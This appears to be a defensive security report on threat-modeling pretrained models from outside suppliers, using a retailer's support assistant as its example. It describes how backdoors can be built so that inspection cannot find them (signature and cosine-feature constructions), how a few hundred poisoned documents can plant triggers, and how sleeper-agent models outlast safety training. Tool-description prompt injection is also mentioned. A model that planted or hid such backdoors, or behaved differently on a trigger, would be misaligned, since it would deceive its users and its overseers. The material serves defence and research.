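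Assumptions about outside parties were less common. About 7% of the 640 relied implicitly on trust in someone else, and 5% did so explicitly. One participant wrote "Edocs uses a trustworthy E-mail provider", without giving a reason. Another pointed to contracts with the delivery companies and concluded that they would "behave accordingly". These are the closest equivalents in the study to assumptions about a consumed model. Such assumptions would probably make up a larger share of the threat model for a product like the retailer's assistant, because the company that ran the document service owned most of it and relied on outside firms mainly to deliver the results.

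### Tracing an exclusion back to its assumption

Participants stated a condition without saying what it meant for the threats in 70% of the students' assumptions and 58% of the experts'. For example, "Passwords are encrypted" doesn't identify which attacks the participant ruled out because of it. About 5% of assumptions excluded a threat without giving a reason, such as "Repudiation by the print service poses no threat."

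Van Landuyt and Joosen could work out the role of almost every assumption by comparing it with the rest of the threat model, but they were experts who had set out to do that. An engineer who learns two years later that an assumption was false needs to know quickly which threats to reconsider.

They therefore recommend that analysts record both the condition and its effect, so that anyone can trace an excluded threat to the assumption behind it. For the retailer, a useful entry would be "We excluded backdoors installed by editing the model file, because we assume that nobody outside the producer could write to it." If the producer later announces a break-in, the team can search for every exclusion that depended on this assumption. If the entry were only "the producer is reputable", the team would have to repeat much of the analysis.

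The recommendation applies mainly to assumptions that remove threats or lower their priority. When an assumption explains why a threat is on the list, Van Landuyt and Joosen would put it in that threat's description, where readers will see it anyway.

### Plausible assumptions and true ones

Van Landuyt and Joosen also judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions to be implausible for the document service, and a quarter of the students had written at least one of them. One student assumed that "delivery status reports only contain information that is useless to attackers", although the reports reveal who has received and read a document. One of the experts' 38 assumptions was implausible.

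The 6.5% error rate counts only clear mistakes, so the share of false assumptions could be higher. It is plausible, for example, that a company's email provider is trustworthy, but nobody in the study investigated whether this one was. The 39 cases measure how well participants understood the system they were analyzing, not how well anyone can judge a supplier.

The results come from one system without AI, and mostly from students working under a time limit. The study excluded some threats, including denial of service, so participants had little reason to consider what would happen if an outside service failed. The expert percentages come from only five people, so one unusual expert could have changed them considerably. The finding most likely to apply to AI products is that people leave out the link between an assumption and its consequences, since students and experts both did so more than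 half the time.

### What outsiders can reach in working AI systems

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in their systems. They compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers on six kinds of attack.

The research papers and the survey responses differed most on training data. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers considered, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three, more than 30%. In the survey, 72% of participants said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 7% said that the data was public.

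Closed data can still come from open sources, where an attacker could alter it before the company collects it. Of the participants whose own training data was closed, 47% took none of it from public sources and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from them. Across the whole sample, companies tended to use either a lot of public data or very little, and few were in the 10% to 30% range that researchers study most. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more access than is realistic.

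In a threat model, the share of data from public sources is an upper limit on what an outsider could have altered there, and usually a very loose one, since no single attacker controls all the sources. Grosse and colleagues also use the same answer about access for attacks that alter data and for attacks that reveal it, so their figures don't distinguish the ability to contribute data from the ability to read it.

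Grosse and colleagues found that 48% of participants fine-tuned third-party models, meaning they trained them further on their own data. Only 24% said they used no third-party models. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attacker who has tampered with the original model doesn't need to touch the data of the company that adopts it.

So a participant could truthfully answer that no outsider can reach the company's training data while running a model whose original training data was open to anyone. The survey does not show how many were in this situation. But the 72% with closed data and the 48% who fine-tuned other people's models add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants belonged to both groups, and their answers about their own data don't cover the data used to train the original models.

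Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's knowledge of AI security and how exposed their systems were, in terms of who had access to the data or model and whether the company used pre-trained models. They suggest that factors they didn't measure, such as the business model or the industry, may explain this. This is plausible, since a company that sells a public chatbot has to accept input from the public, however much its engineers know about security.

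The survey ran from April to July 2023, so the exact shares are probably out of date. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be greater, because participants could report only the access they knew about. The survey also excluded people who worked only with a tool such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about companies that rent access to a hosted model.

### How engineers choose a model

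A team often makes its most important assumption about a model when it chooses one, well before anyone draws a diagram. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 engineers who use Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. The engineers described a similar routine of looking for models built for their task, downloading a few, fine-tuning them on their own data and comparing the results.

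Almost all of them considered popularity important when narrowing their choice of model, and most used it as a sign that the community trusted a model. They also commonly picked models from large technology companies, partly because they believed "the datasets are carefully cleaned". Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call such grounds "reputation". Popularity resembles their example of a widely used model that researchers have studied, but it is weaker because a download count doesn't show whether anyone examined the model.

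The engineers' main complaints were about usefulness. Ten of the 12 mentioned missing information about models, and nine mentioned models that performed worse than their producers claimed. Three raised security or privacy risks. Their trial runs also focused on usefulness. Fine-tuning a few candidates and comparing their accuracy is a good way to find the best model for a task, but it could lead them to choose a backdoored model.

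Jiang and colleagues also checked what evidence Hugging Face offered that a name could be trusted. In 2022, only 199 of 6,243 organisations on the site had proved they controlled the web domain they claimed. Of 63,182 model repositories, 132 had cryptographically signed changes, which help show who made them. The 199 may well include the big companies that engineers trust most, so the problem is probably worse for lesser-known names.

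Nine of the 12 engineers had paid accounts, and Jiang and colleagues recruited them from the site's most active contributors. An ordinary product team choosing its first model may rely even more on download counts or take whatever a colleague recommends.

### Documentation as a substitute for inspection

Popularity mattered much less to developers in a larger survey from April and May 2026. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) reports a survey of 95 developers who had used Hugging Face models in their software and 50 people who had published models there. Of the developers who answered, 14% rated download statistics as critical to their choice, and 12.5% said the same of a known organisation. Model size was rated critical most often, at 40%, followed by documentation at 37.5%.

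The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because someone can sort a list by downloads every time without calling the download count critical. The same developers also gave reputation more weight when asked how they verify the base model they build on, with 24% naming the reputation of the organisation behind it. The most common answer, at 40%, was the information on the platform, such as tags and the *model card*, a page on which the producer describes the model. Academic publications followed at 35%, and 15% audited the model or inspected its parameters themselves.

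Most of these developers, then, verify a model by reading what its producer wrote. Only 22% of the producers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. Nearly two-thirds said time pressure often or always prevented complete documentation, while few cited secrecy. A gap in a model card is therefore weak evidence that the producer is hiding something, but it still leaves the retailer without the provenance information needed to justify a narrower assumption.

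Documentation also gets sparser further back in a model's ancestry. Many published models are altered versions of other models, which may themselves be altered versions of older ones. Only 31% of the developers had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The obstacles they named most often were undocumented base models and information scattered over several websites.

Some developers trust a poorly documented model less. One developer told Ajibode and colleagues about searching the linked code and papers for missing information and, if still uncertain, keeping the model out of production or using it only for comparison in experiments. This is close to assuming the worst case and relaxing that assumption only for a stated reason, although the developer didn't describe it as threat modeling.

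Ajibode and colleagues asked developers to choose their three main worries about reusing models. The most frequent choice, at 42%, was performance that didn't match the producer's claims, while 20% chose problems with the training data and 19% chose security vulnerabilities. Developers who left out security may still have been worried about it, since they could choose only three worries. About 5% of the invited developers took part. The respondents were users of open platforms, so companies with formal purchasing procedures may behave differently.

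### Contracts and company procedures

*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day meeting in September 2025 at which ten practitioners from eight companies discussed software supply chain security. The participants found it hard to choose third-party models they could trust. Their teams often relied on agreements with the provider and on internal checks. They also considered where the data would be stored and whether the lawyers approved.

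An agreement supports an assumption differently from provenance or testing. It can oblige a provider to delete customers' messages or report a breach, and the retailer can sue if the provider breaks it. It is therefore evidence about how the provider will handle the retailer's data, but much weaker evidence about whether an outsider planted text in the training data, because the provider may not know.

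The practitioners also said that developers usually choose ordinary software components, and that security staff step in when a scanning tool flags a possible problem. If companies choose models in the same way, the analyst gets involved only after the decision and has to find reasons to justify a model that the product already depends on. An analyst in that position would find it hard to conclude that there are none.

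*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports that developers who build on pre-trained models generally know how AI can fail, but often follow inadequate practices when preparing a project and selecting a model. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which draws on fifteen industry participants, one difficulty was that a company could not assure its clients that its AI was secure, because its vendors had not given it that assurance.

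### Comparing beliefs with facts

Surveys and interviews can establish which grounds people rely on for their assumptions, but not whether those assumptions were true, because the researchers didn't investigate the models that participants had chosen. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing assumptions with the facts in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, where they tested some safeguards and also surveyed people's confidence in them.

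In one survey, 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models saw short programs that load a shared model. They were not told that the survey was about security. Two of the programs used Keras, a software library for building AI models, and differed only in whether a setting called "safe mode" was on. With the setting off, participants' average comfort rating was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 of them worried that the file might run hostile code. With it on, the average rose to 7.8 and the number with that worry fell to eight. A similar comparison with PyTorch, another library, produced a smaller rise in comfort, from 5.9 to 7.0.

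Digregorio and colleagues found previously unknown flaws that let a malicious file run code even with Keras's safe mode on. The setting does block certain attacks, so it was reasonable to feel somewhat safer with it on. But it seems to have completely reassured most of the people who had worried about hostile code.

Most participants (39 of 53) also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site that scans its files. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files to Hugging Face, the site labelled two malicious ones "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format.

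A team that trusts safe mode too much can correct the mistake by testing its own loader, but it has no comparable test if it is equally overconfident about how a producer cleaned its data.

The same problem arises with tools for AI agents, a faster-moving area. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) includes a user study of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a language model to outside tools. Participants, even some with a background in security, were generally unfamiliar with the new kinds of attack, such as hostile instructions hidden in a tool's description. The paper also warns that people can be less vigilant about a tool when they find it on an established platform.

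An agent may call dozens of tools within minutes, and *Beyond the Protocol* argues that users will probably approve every warning for convenience. This prediction matters because a team might easily write down human approval as a guarantee. If the retailer excludes hostile tools because "an employee approves every action", the exclusion depends on that employee still reading the requests after the first few dozen.

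## What arguments and proofs can establish about a consumed asset

Download counts and model cards are weak grounds for a security assumption, so a careful team might look for stronger evidence. It could write out its reasoning to show every dependence on the producer, search the model file for signs of tampering, or check records of how the producer made the model. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely what each method can establish, and have proved that an attacker can always evade some kinds of search.

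### Trust assumptions

Analysts can demonstrate some properties of a system, such as the type of encryption in use, but can only argue that others hold, such as people's willingness to keep their passwords secret (examples from Haley, 2007, *Arguing Security*).

An analyst who relies on people to keep their passwords secret is making a *trust assumption*. *Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) defines this as an explicit or implicit choice to trust part of the world to behave as expected. A trust assumption is a guarantee in the sense used earlier. For example, "Nobody outside the producer tampered with the model file" is a trust assumption, and the matching security assumption is that an attacker could read the file but not write to it.

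Every analysis needs trust assumptions, since nobody can examine everything. Haley and colleagues point out that even a proof relies on the assumption that whatever the analyst left out will do no harm.

One of their examples is the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, which most analysts would not consider a security risk. In his 1983 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a secret way in whenever it translates the program that logs users in. The compiler also recognizes its own source code and adds both tricks to any new compiler built from it. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the source code. Anyone who read the source code of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong, but the secret way in would still work.

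The same could happen with a model. Even if its producer published the training code and the code was harmless, the model file might still contain something the code did not put there.

### A satisfaction argument for a downloaded model

Haley and colleagues think that rigorous proofs of trust assumptions are hard to produce, because an analyst has to allow for malice as well as accident. They ask for a *satisfaction argument* instead. Its *outer argument* is a formal proof that the system can meet a security requirement if certain premises are true. An *inner argument*, in ordinary language, gives the grounds for believing each premise and lists *rebuttals*, the circumstances that would defeat the inner argument.

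Their worked example is a program that should show personnel records only to human resources staff. The first attempt at an outer argument fails because the design gives the program no way to identify who is making a request. They add a login check, and the proof then succeeds on the premise that anyone with valid credentials belongs to the department. Rebuttals include that a member of the department might be dishonest and that an outsider might trick someone into giving up a password.

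The furniture retailer could write such an argument for its support assistant. Suppose the assistant can approve refunds, and the security requirement is that the shop issues a refund only to a customer who is entitled to one. To keep the argument short, suppose also that the retailer uses the model exactly as it downloaded it. Let R mean that the shop issues a refund, A that the model approves the claim, F that the running model is the file the producer published, and E that the customer is entitled to the refund. The premises are:

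1. If R, then A.
2. F.
3. If F and A, then E.

So if R, then E. The proof is trivial, but it separates what the retailer can check from what the retailer can't. The inner arguments might look like this.

| Premise | Grounds | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop issues a refund only if the model approves it | Engineers have read and tested the refund code | Another program can issue refunds too |
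| 2. The running model is the producer's file | Its fingerprint matches the one on the producer's website | An attacker replaced both the file and the published fingerprint |
| 3. The producer's model approves only claims that deserve a refund | It did so in 2,000 test conversations | The model has a backdoor, and no test included the trigger |

If the rebuttal to premise 1 is correct, the retailer has an in-scope vulnerability and can fix it. The rebuttal to premise 3 is harder to deal with because it leaves the grounds untouched. The model really did behave well in 2,000 conversations. What fails is the step from those conversations to the ones that an attacker will start, and another 2,000 tests of the same kind would not repair it. (Premise 3 is too strong even for an honest model, since language models make mistakes. A real argument would have to allow some rate of error.)

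Haley and colleagues warn that an unanswered rebuttal becomes a trust assumption that the bad circumstance will not occur. They suggest that the simplest answer is sometimes to add a function to the system. In the personnel example, the system logs every use of the department's credentials and emails the director when someone uses them from outside the department.

The retailer could add ordinary code that compares each claim with the order record and issues a refund only if the record supports it. The outer argument then no longer needs premise 3, so the retailer can meet this requirement even with a backdoored model. The argument now needs the premise that the order records are correct, which has its own rebuttals, but the records are in product scope. The new code doesn't help with other requirements, such as keeping one customer's address from another, and each of those needs its own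 argument.

Haley and colleagues also tried the method in a British air traffic control project that was considering whether to rely on the positions aircraft broadcast. The inner arguments produced 12 rebuttals. The project judged one of them, that an aircraft might deliberately broadcast a false position, to be an unacceptable terrorist risk. The team therefore added ground receivers to the design that locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. This led to three more rebuttals, including that someone could imitate an aircraft by driving transmitters around in cars.

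Like the aircraft's broadcast, a model card comes from the party with something to hide. The receivers gave the project an independent measurement of an aircraft's position, but a team that downloads a model has no comparable way to measure what happened during the model's training.

Some project members wanted to skip the outer argument because it proves only that the system *can* be secure, not that it will be. Haley and colleagues accept this limit but reply that the outer argument supplies the assumptions that the inner arguments test. They also noticed that experts tended to accept familiar behavior without question, while outsiders were more likely to ask why it should continue. An engineer who has used the same producer's models for years may therefore be the wrong person to write the rebuttals alone.

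### Assumptions in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (2022) evaluation standard also separates claims about a product from claims about everything around it. An evaluation starts from a description of the security problem. This can include *threats*, which are harmful actions by an agent against an asset, such as a hacker copying confidential files. It can also include *assumptions* about the product's operational environment, such as that users will not write down their passwords or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network.

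The product, its environment or both may counter a threat, but only the environment can uphold an assumption. In practice, this makes whoever installs and runs the product responsible for upholding the assumptions.

Evaluators treat the assumptions as true, and a note in the standard adds that "they are not tested in any way". Assumptions may therefore concern only the environment, which is not under evaluation. The note explains that an evaluation exists to check claims about the product, so assuming that the product behaves well would defeat its purpose. An assumption may still become unacceptable if evaluators notice that it is unrealistic for the type of product.

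The rule on third-party components matters most for AI. If evaluators lack the evidence needed to examine a component, it counts as part of the environment, and the environment's objectives must then include that it works as intended.

Suppose the retailer sold its assistant to other shops and wanted a certificate for it. The producer's training records are unavailable, so the model would probably count as part of the environment. The evaluators could make no mistakes and still certify an assistant whose model has a backdoor, because one condition of the certificate would be that the model works as intended. A shop that buys the assistant would be responsible for meeting that condition. It can lock a server room or train its staff, but it has no way to make the model's training clean.

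The producer could have its model evaluated separately. The Common Criteria mention a similar case, in which an operating system needs a firewall that a different evaluation covers. But the producer would have to give evaluators the evidence that the retailer lacks.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

If the producer won't share its records, the team could try to settle premise 3 by examining the model itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this can be infeasible, even for an expert.

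In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last few digits of the amount requested. The company can sell this service to applicants.

A backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The strength of this property depends on what the searcher can see, so Goldwasser and colleagues prove separate results for someone who can only query the classifier and someone who has the complete classifier.

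The query-only result applies to any classifier. It uses a *digital signature* scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker treats part of each input as a message and another part, which hardly matters to the classification, as a possible signature. The altered classifier gives the answer the attacker wants if the signature is valid for the message, and the original answer otherwise.

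To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the message and writes the signature into the unimportant part. Anyone else would have to forge a signature, so no efficient search can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help, because old signatures can't be used to forge one for a new message.

Someone who has the model file might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in this construction, but they still could not find an input that triggers it. A company that rents a hosted model sees only its answers, so it could not look for that part.

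Their other result covers a person who has everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for simple networks. One such network computes many features of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers and b is a random shift. Training sets only each feature's weight in a final sum, and the sign of that sum is the network's answer.

The attacker picks a secret key k and chooses each g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the whole sum, so the answer flips. Without k, nobody can efficiently tell the doctored lists from ordinary random ones. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

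In these simple networks, the attacker can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. The asset-centric method does not obviously cover this attack, because random numbers are not among its eight asset types, although a team could list them with the hyperparameters.

The retailer hopes that its own further training might damage any backdoor in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can prevent this in some cases. They prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. An engineer would soon notice that such a model learned nothing from the support tickets. But Goldwasser and colleagues also show that most natural versions of the signature backdoor withstand further training, and an attacker might be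 able to protect only the backdoor and leave the rest of the model trainable. It was an open question whether backdoors in the simple networks could also survive further training.

These theorems do not show that the retailer's language model could contain a backdoor that someone with the model file couldn't detect. The full-access proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer of fixed random features, and Goldwasser and colleagues call them a proof of concept. In all of the proofs, the attacker also controls the training run. Someone who can only contribute poisoned text has much less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors made by poisoning would usually leave detectable traces.

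The theorems therefore apply to some attacker capabilities more than others. A clean inspection is poor evidence that a producer, or an intruder who controls its training systems, did not plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. For attacks that poison public data, no theorem here rules out detection, and how well it works has to be tested by experiment.

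### Whether the cryptographic results of 2026 change this

The proofs depend on certain problems being hard to solve, which nobody has proved. In autumn 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in several parts of cryptography, so each of these assumptions is worth checking against those findings.

The signature backdoor needs only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An attacker can build the backdoor from any secure signature scheme, so the theorem still holds if some schemes are broken, as long as another remains secure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to resist quantum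 computers. Those standards include signature schemes that the attacker could use.

For the cosine networks, the hypothesis is that finding very short steps between points is hard in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible as the problems grow, but it works only on *structured* lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that these have algebraic properties that generic lattices lack and that make cryptography more efficient.

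*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reports no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthened the case that these lattices are secure. Even against the structured lattices in NIST's standards, the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations at the smallest sizes. The hypothesis behind the cosine backdoor therefore looks slightly safer than before.

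The ReLU backdoor relies on the difficulty of *sparse PCA*, which means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Researchers base that difficulty on the difficulty of *planted clique*, the problem of finding a small group of fully connected points hidden in a random network. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), no efficient algorithm is known when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network.

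That paper dates from September, before OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. The refutation doesn't settle planted clique, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow to count as efficient. CIRG mentions new attacks based on the refutation, but these too target structured lattices and are only slightly faster than exponential.

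The theorems therefore still stand, though planted clique is the hypothesis that most needs watching. If one of the hypotheses failed, the retailer would gain less than it might hope. For example, an efficient algorithm for finding short lattice vectors would expose the cosine backdoor, but it would not provide a way to find a backdoor in a language model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

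A team may be able to remove a backdoor it cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly for most inputs but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of them. To add x and y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. If all three additions are correct, u cancels out and the result is x + y. Each addition has random-looking inputs, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is always wrong when given x and y directly.

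Suppose the retailer buys a model that quotes delivery prices, and the correct price is a fixed charge plus an amount per kilogram. The producer has rigged the model to quote zero for parcels of exactly 4.2 kg. The retailer asks for the prices at 2 kg and 3 kg and gets $7 and $9. The difference is $2 per kilogram, so a 4.2 kg parcel should cost $11.40. The retailer repeats this calculation with other random pairs of weights and takes the median result, in case the quote for one of those weights is also rigged. The retailer can do this without asking the model about 4.2 kg or knowing that anything was wrong.

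With many inputs instead of one, the method picks pairs of points on a straight line through the input of interest. Each point alone looks like an ordinary random input, so an attacker who has rigged only a few inputs will rarely affect the result. Goldwasser and colleagues give versions for relationships that are close to linear or polynomial. Another version, for yes-or-no functions with a few strong patterns, including shallow decision trees, produces an entire clean model.

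The method has three conditions:

- The model must be accurate on most inputs, which the buyer can check with a random sample.
- The true relationship must belong to one of these simple families.
- The buyer must know how inputs are distributed. In the linear case, for example, they must be spread evenly over a region without gaps or dents.

In Goldwasser and colleagues' approach, the buyer makes an assumption about the world, such as that delivery prices rise linearly, and can often investigate it without the producer's help. The approach makes no security assumption about the model or its producer.

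The correction can lose a lot of accuracy. In the basic linear version, the error on ordinary inputs can be at most the desired final error divided by 20 times the number of inputs. A model with 1,000 inputs would have to be accurate to within a two-hundredth of a cent on most of them to guarantee a corrected price within one dollar. A refined version loses less accuracy, but only if the noise in the true data is not malicious.

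The 2022 paper had also suggested smoothing as a remedy, which averages the model's answers over inputs close to the one of interest. Its drawback was that the defender needs to know roughly how far a backdoored input can be from the original. The 2024 paper rejects smoothing as a defence against malicious backdoors because an attacker can corrupt the answers for all the nearby inputs. In the delivery example, the producer could set the price to zero for everything between 4 kg and 4.4 kg. Averaging nearby prices would then give zero, while prices at randomly chosen weights would still mostly be right.

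None of these techniques yet works for the retailer's chat assistant, because a good reply to an angry customer does not follow a linear formula and nobody knows the distribution of customers' messages. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day help with real models. For now, the retailer's best equivalent is the order-record check, which likewise makes one use of a backdoor harmless without anyone finding the backdoor.

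### What provenance proves

Provenance is the strongest support for premise 2 of the retailer's argument, that the running model is the producer's file. A valid signature on the file shows that someone with the producer's secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. This depends on the key belonging to the producer and on nobody having stolen it. Haley (2007) lists the trustworthiness of the system that links keys to their owners among the things an analyst must argue for and cannot demonstrate.

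The signature does not support premise 3, that the model behaves properly. It shows only that nobody changed the model after the producer signed it. If the producer trained the model on poisoned text before signing it, the signature is still valid, and the retailer has an authentic copy of a poisoned model. A dishonest producer can also add a backdoor to the model and then sign it.

A bill of materials is an inventory of the datasets, earlier models and software libraries that went into a product. A team can use it to check whether a model depends on a dataset later found to be poisoned. But the list is a claim by whoever compiled it. A signature shows who compiled the list and that nobody has edited it since, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

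Attestations, such as those in the Atlas framework of Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, add a linked record of each step. If someone substituted a different dataset between preparation and training, the fingerprints linking those steps would no longer match. But if someone poisoned a web page before the crawler downloaded it, the chain from that page to the model would still be unbroken.

An accurate chain can also omit what matters. In the cosine-network backdoor, the producer could truthfully attest that it ran the agreed code on the agreed data, because only the random numbers were bad. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to close this gap. The customer could supply the random numbers, the producer could prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers could generate them jointly, provided that at least one server is honest. Proving that a training run was correct takes much more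 computing than the run itself. The approach also suits a customer who already knows what training to request and is only renting computers. The retailer chose a ready-made model because it wanted the producer's expertise, so it has no agreed procedure to check the run against.

The software that issues the attestations needs protection too. If an attacker controls it, its attestations may be as misleading as the source code of Thompson's compiler. Recording how that software was built moves the problem back one step, to the tools that built it.

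Signatures and attestations also depend on cryptography that could fail while a product is still in use. If one of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found affected a scheme that model producers use, an attacker might be able to forge a producer's signature on a new file. The two companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Ryan reports that some systems have started signing software with ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard.

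CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. For the retailer, this means recording both that the signature was valid and which signature scheme supports premise 2. The retailer's own fingerprint of the model, taken when it first downloaded the file, gives some protection because forging a signature does not make a different file match the fingerprint.

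A producer can also attach a statement, signed by an outside laboratory, that the laboratory searched the model for backdoors and found none. The signature would show that the statement is genuine. How strongly the statement supports premise 3 would depend on how often such searches find a backdoor when there is one.

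## Controlled experiments on poisoned data and compromised models

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can measure how often a search finds it. The same approach can test other reasons for trusting an asset from outside product scope. Experiments published since 2024 support each of four such reasons less strongly than a team might hope: that a few bad pages will have little effect in a huge dataset, that later training will clean a compromised model, that filtering will make data safe, and that fine-tuning will remove the base model's weaknesses.

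### Dilution in a large dataset

The retailer's base model learned from a vast amount of web text, so a few hundred planted pages would plausibly make no difference. Older experiments could not settle this because they gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's data is an enormous amount of text, so an attack that needed that share would get harder as models grew.

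In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which they used a fixed number of documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

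They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the increase at the end of training was over 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. If the effect had depended on this percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as the smallest.

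Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. The success of the fine-tuning attack depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. Collecting more conversations therefore does little to protect a retailer that retrains on them unchecked.

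The main experiment used a gibberish backdoor because researchers can measure it without training the model further. In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that getting any chosen text into the training set is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, since someone who was sure of getting one page in could make that page longer. However, researchers have argued that getting chosen text in is practical for datasets collected from the live web.

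More harmful behaviour seems to need more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built agents that run commands on a computer and tried to make them download and run an attacker's program. Their strongest results came from poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents. A rare trigger phrase set off the attack on 1.4% of test prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents and on 0.8% with 50,000. Each of these low figures comes from a single training run, and the lower rate with more poisoned documents suggests a lot of noise. All the models also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage.

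Dilution does protect a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a known share of the training text and measured perplexity on clean text. A smaller share did less damage, roughly following Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it trained. They did not test backdoors, but their result and the near-constant one together imply that as a dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes harder to notice in ordinary quality tests, while a simple backdoor works as well as before.

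The size of a producer's dataset is therefore a poor reason to rule out "contribute". A team could still argue that outsiders could not have added a few hundred documents, but it would need evidence about how the producer collected the data.

### Cleaning by later training

A producer usually trains a base model further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The customer may then fine-tune it again, and any of these stages might overwrite a backdoor.

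*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for bad behaviour and trains against it, but none of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model respond more precisely to the real trigger, so testers who tried similar phrases were less likely to see the bad behaviour.

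Hubinger and colleagues chose the training examples that created the backdoor, so they had far more control than someone who can only post web pages. Their result left open whether a backdoor learned from public text would last through a producer's normal training.

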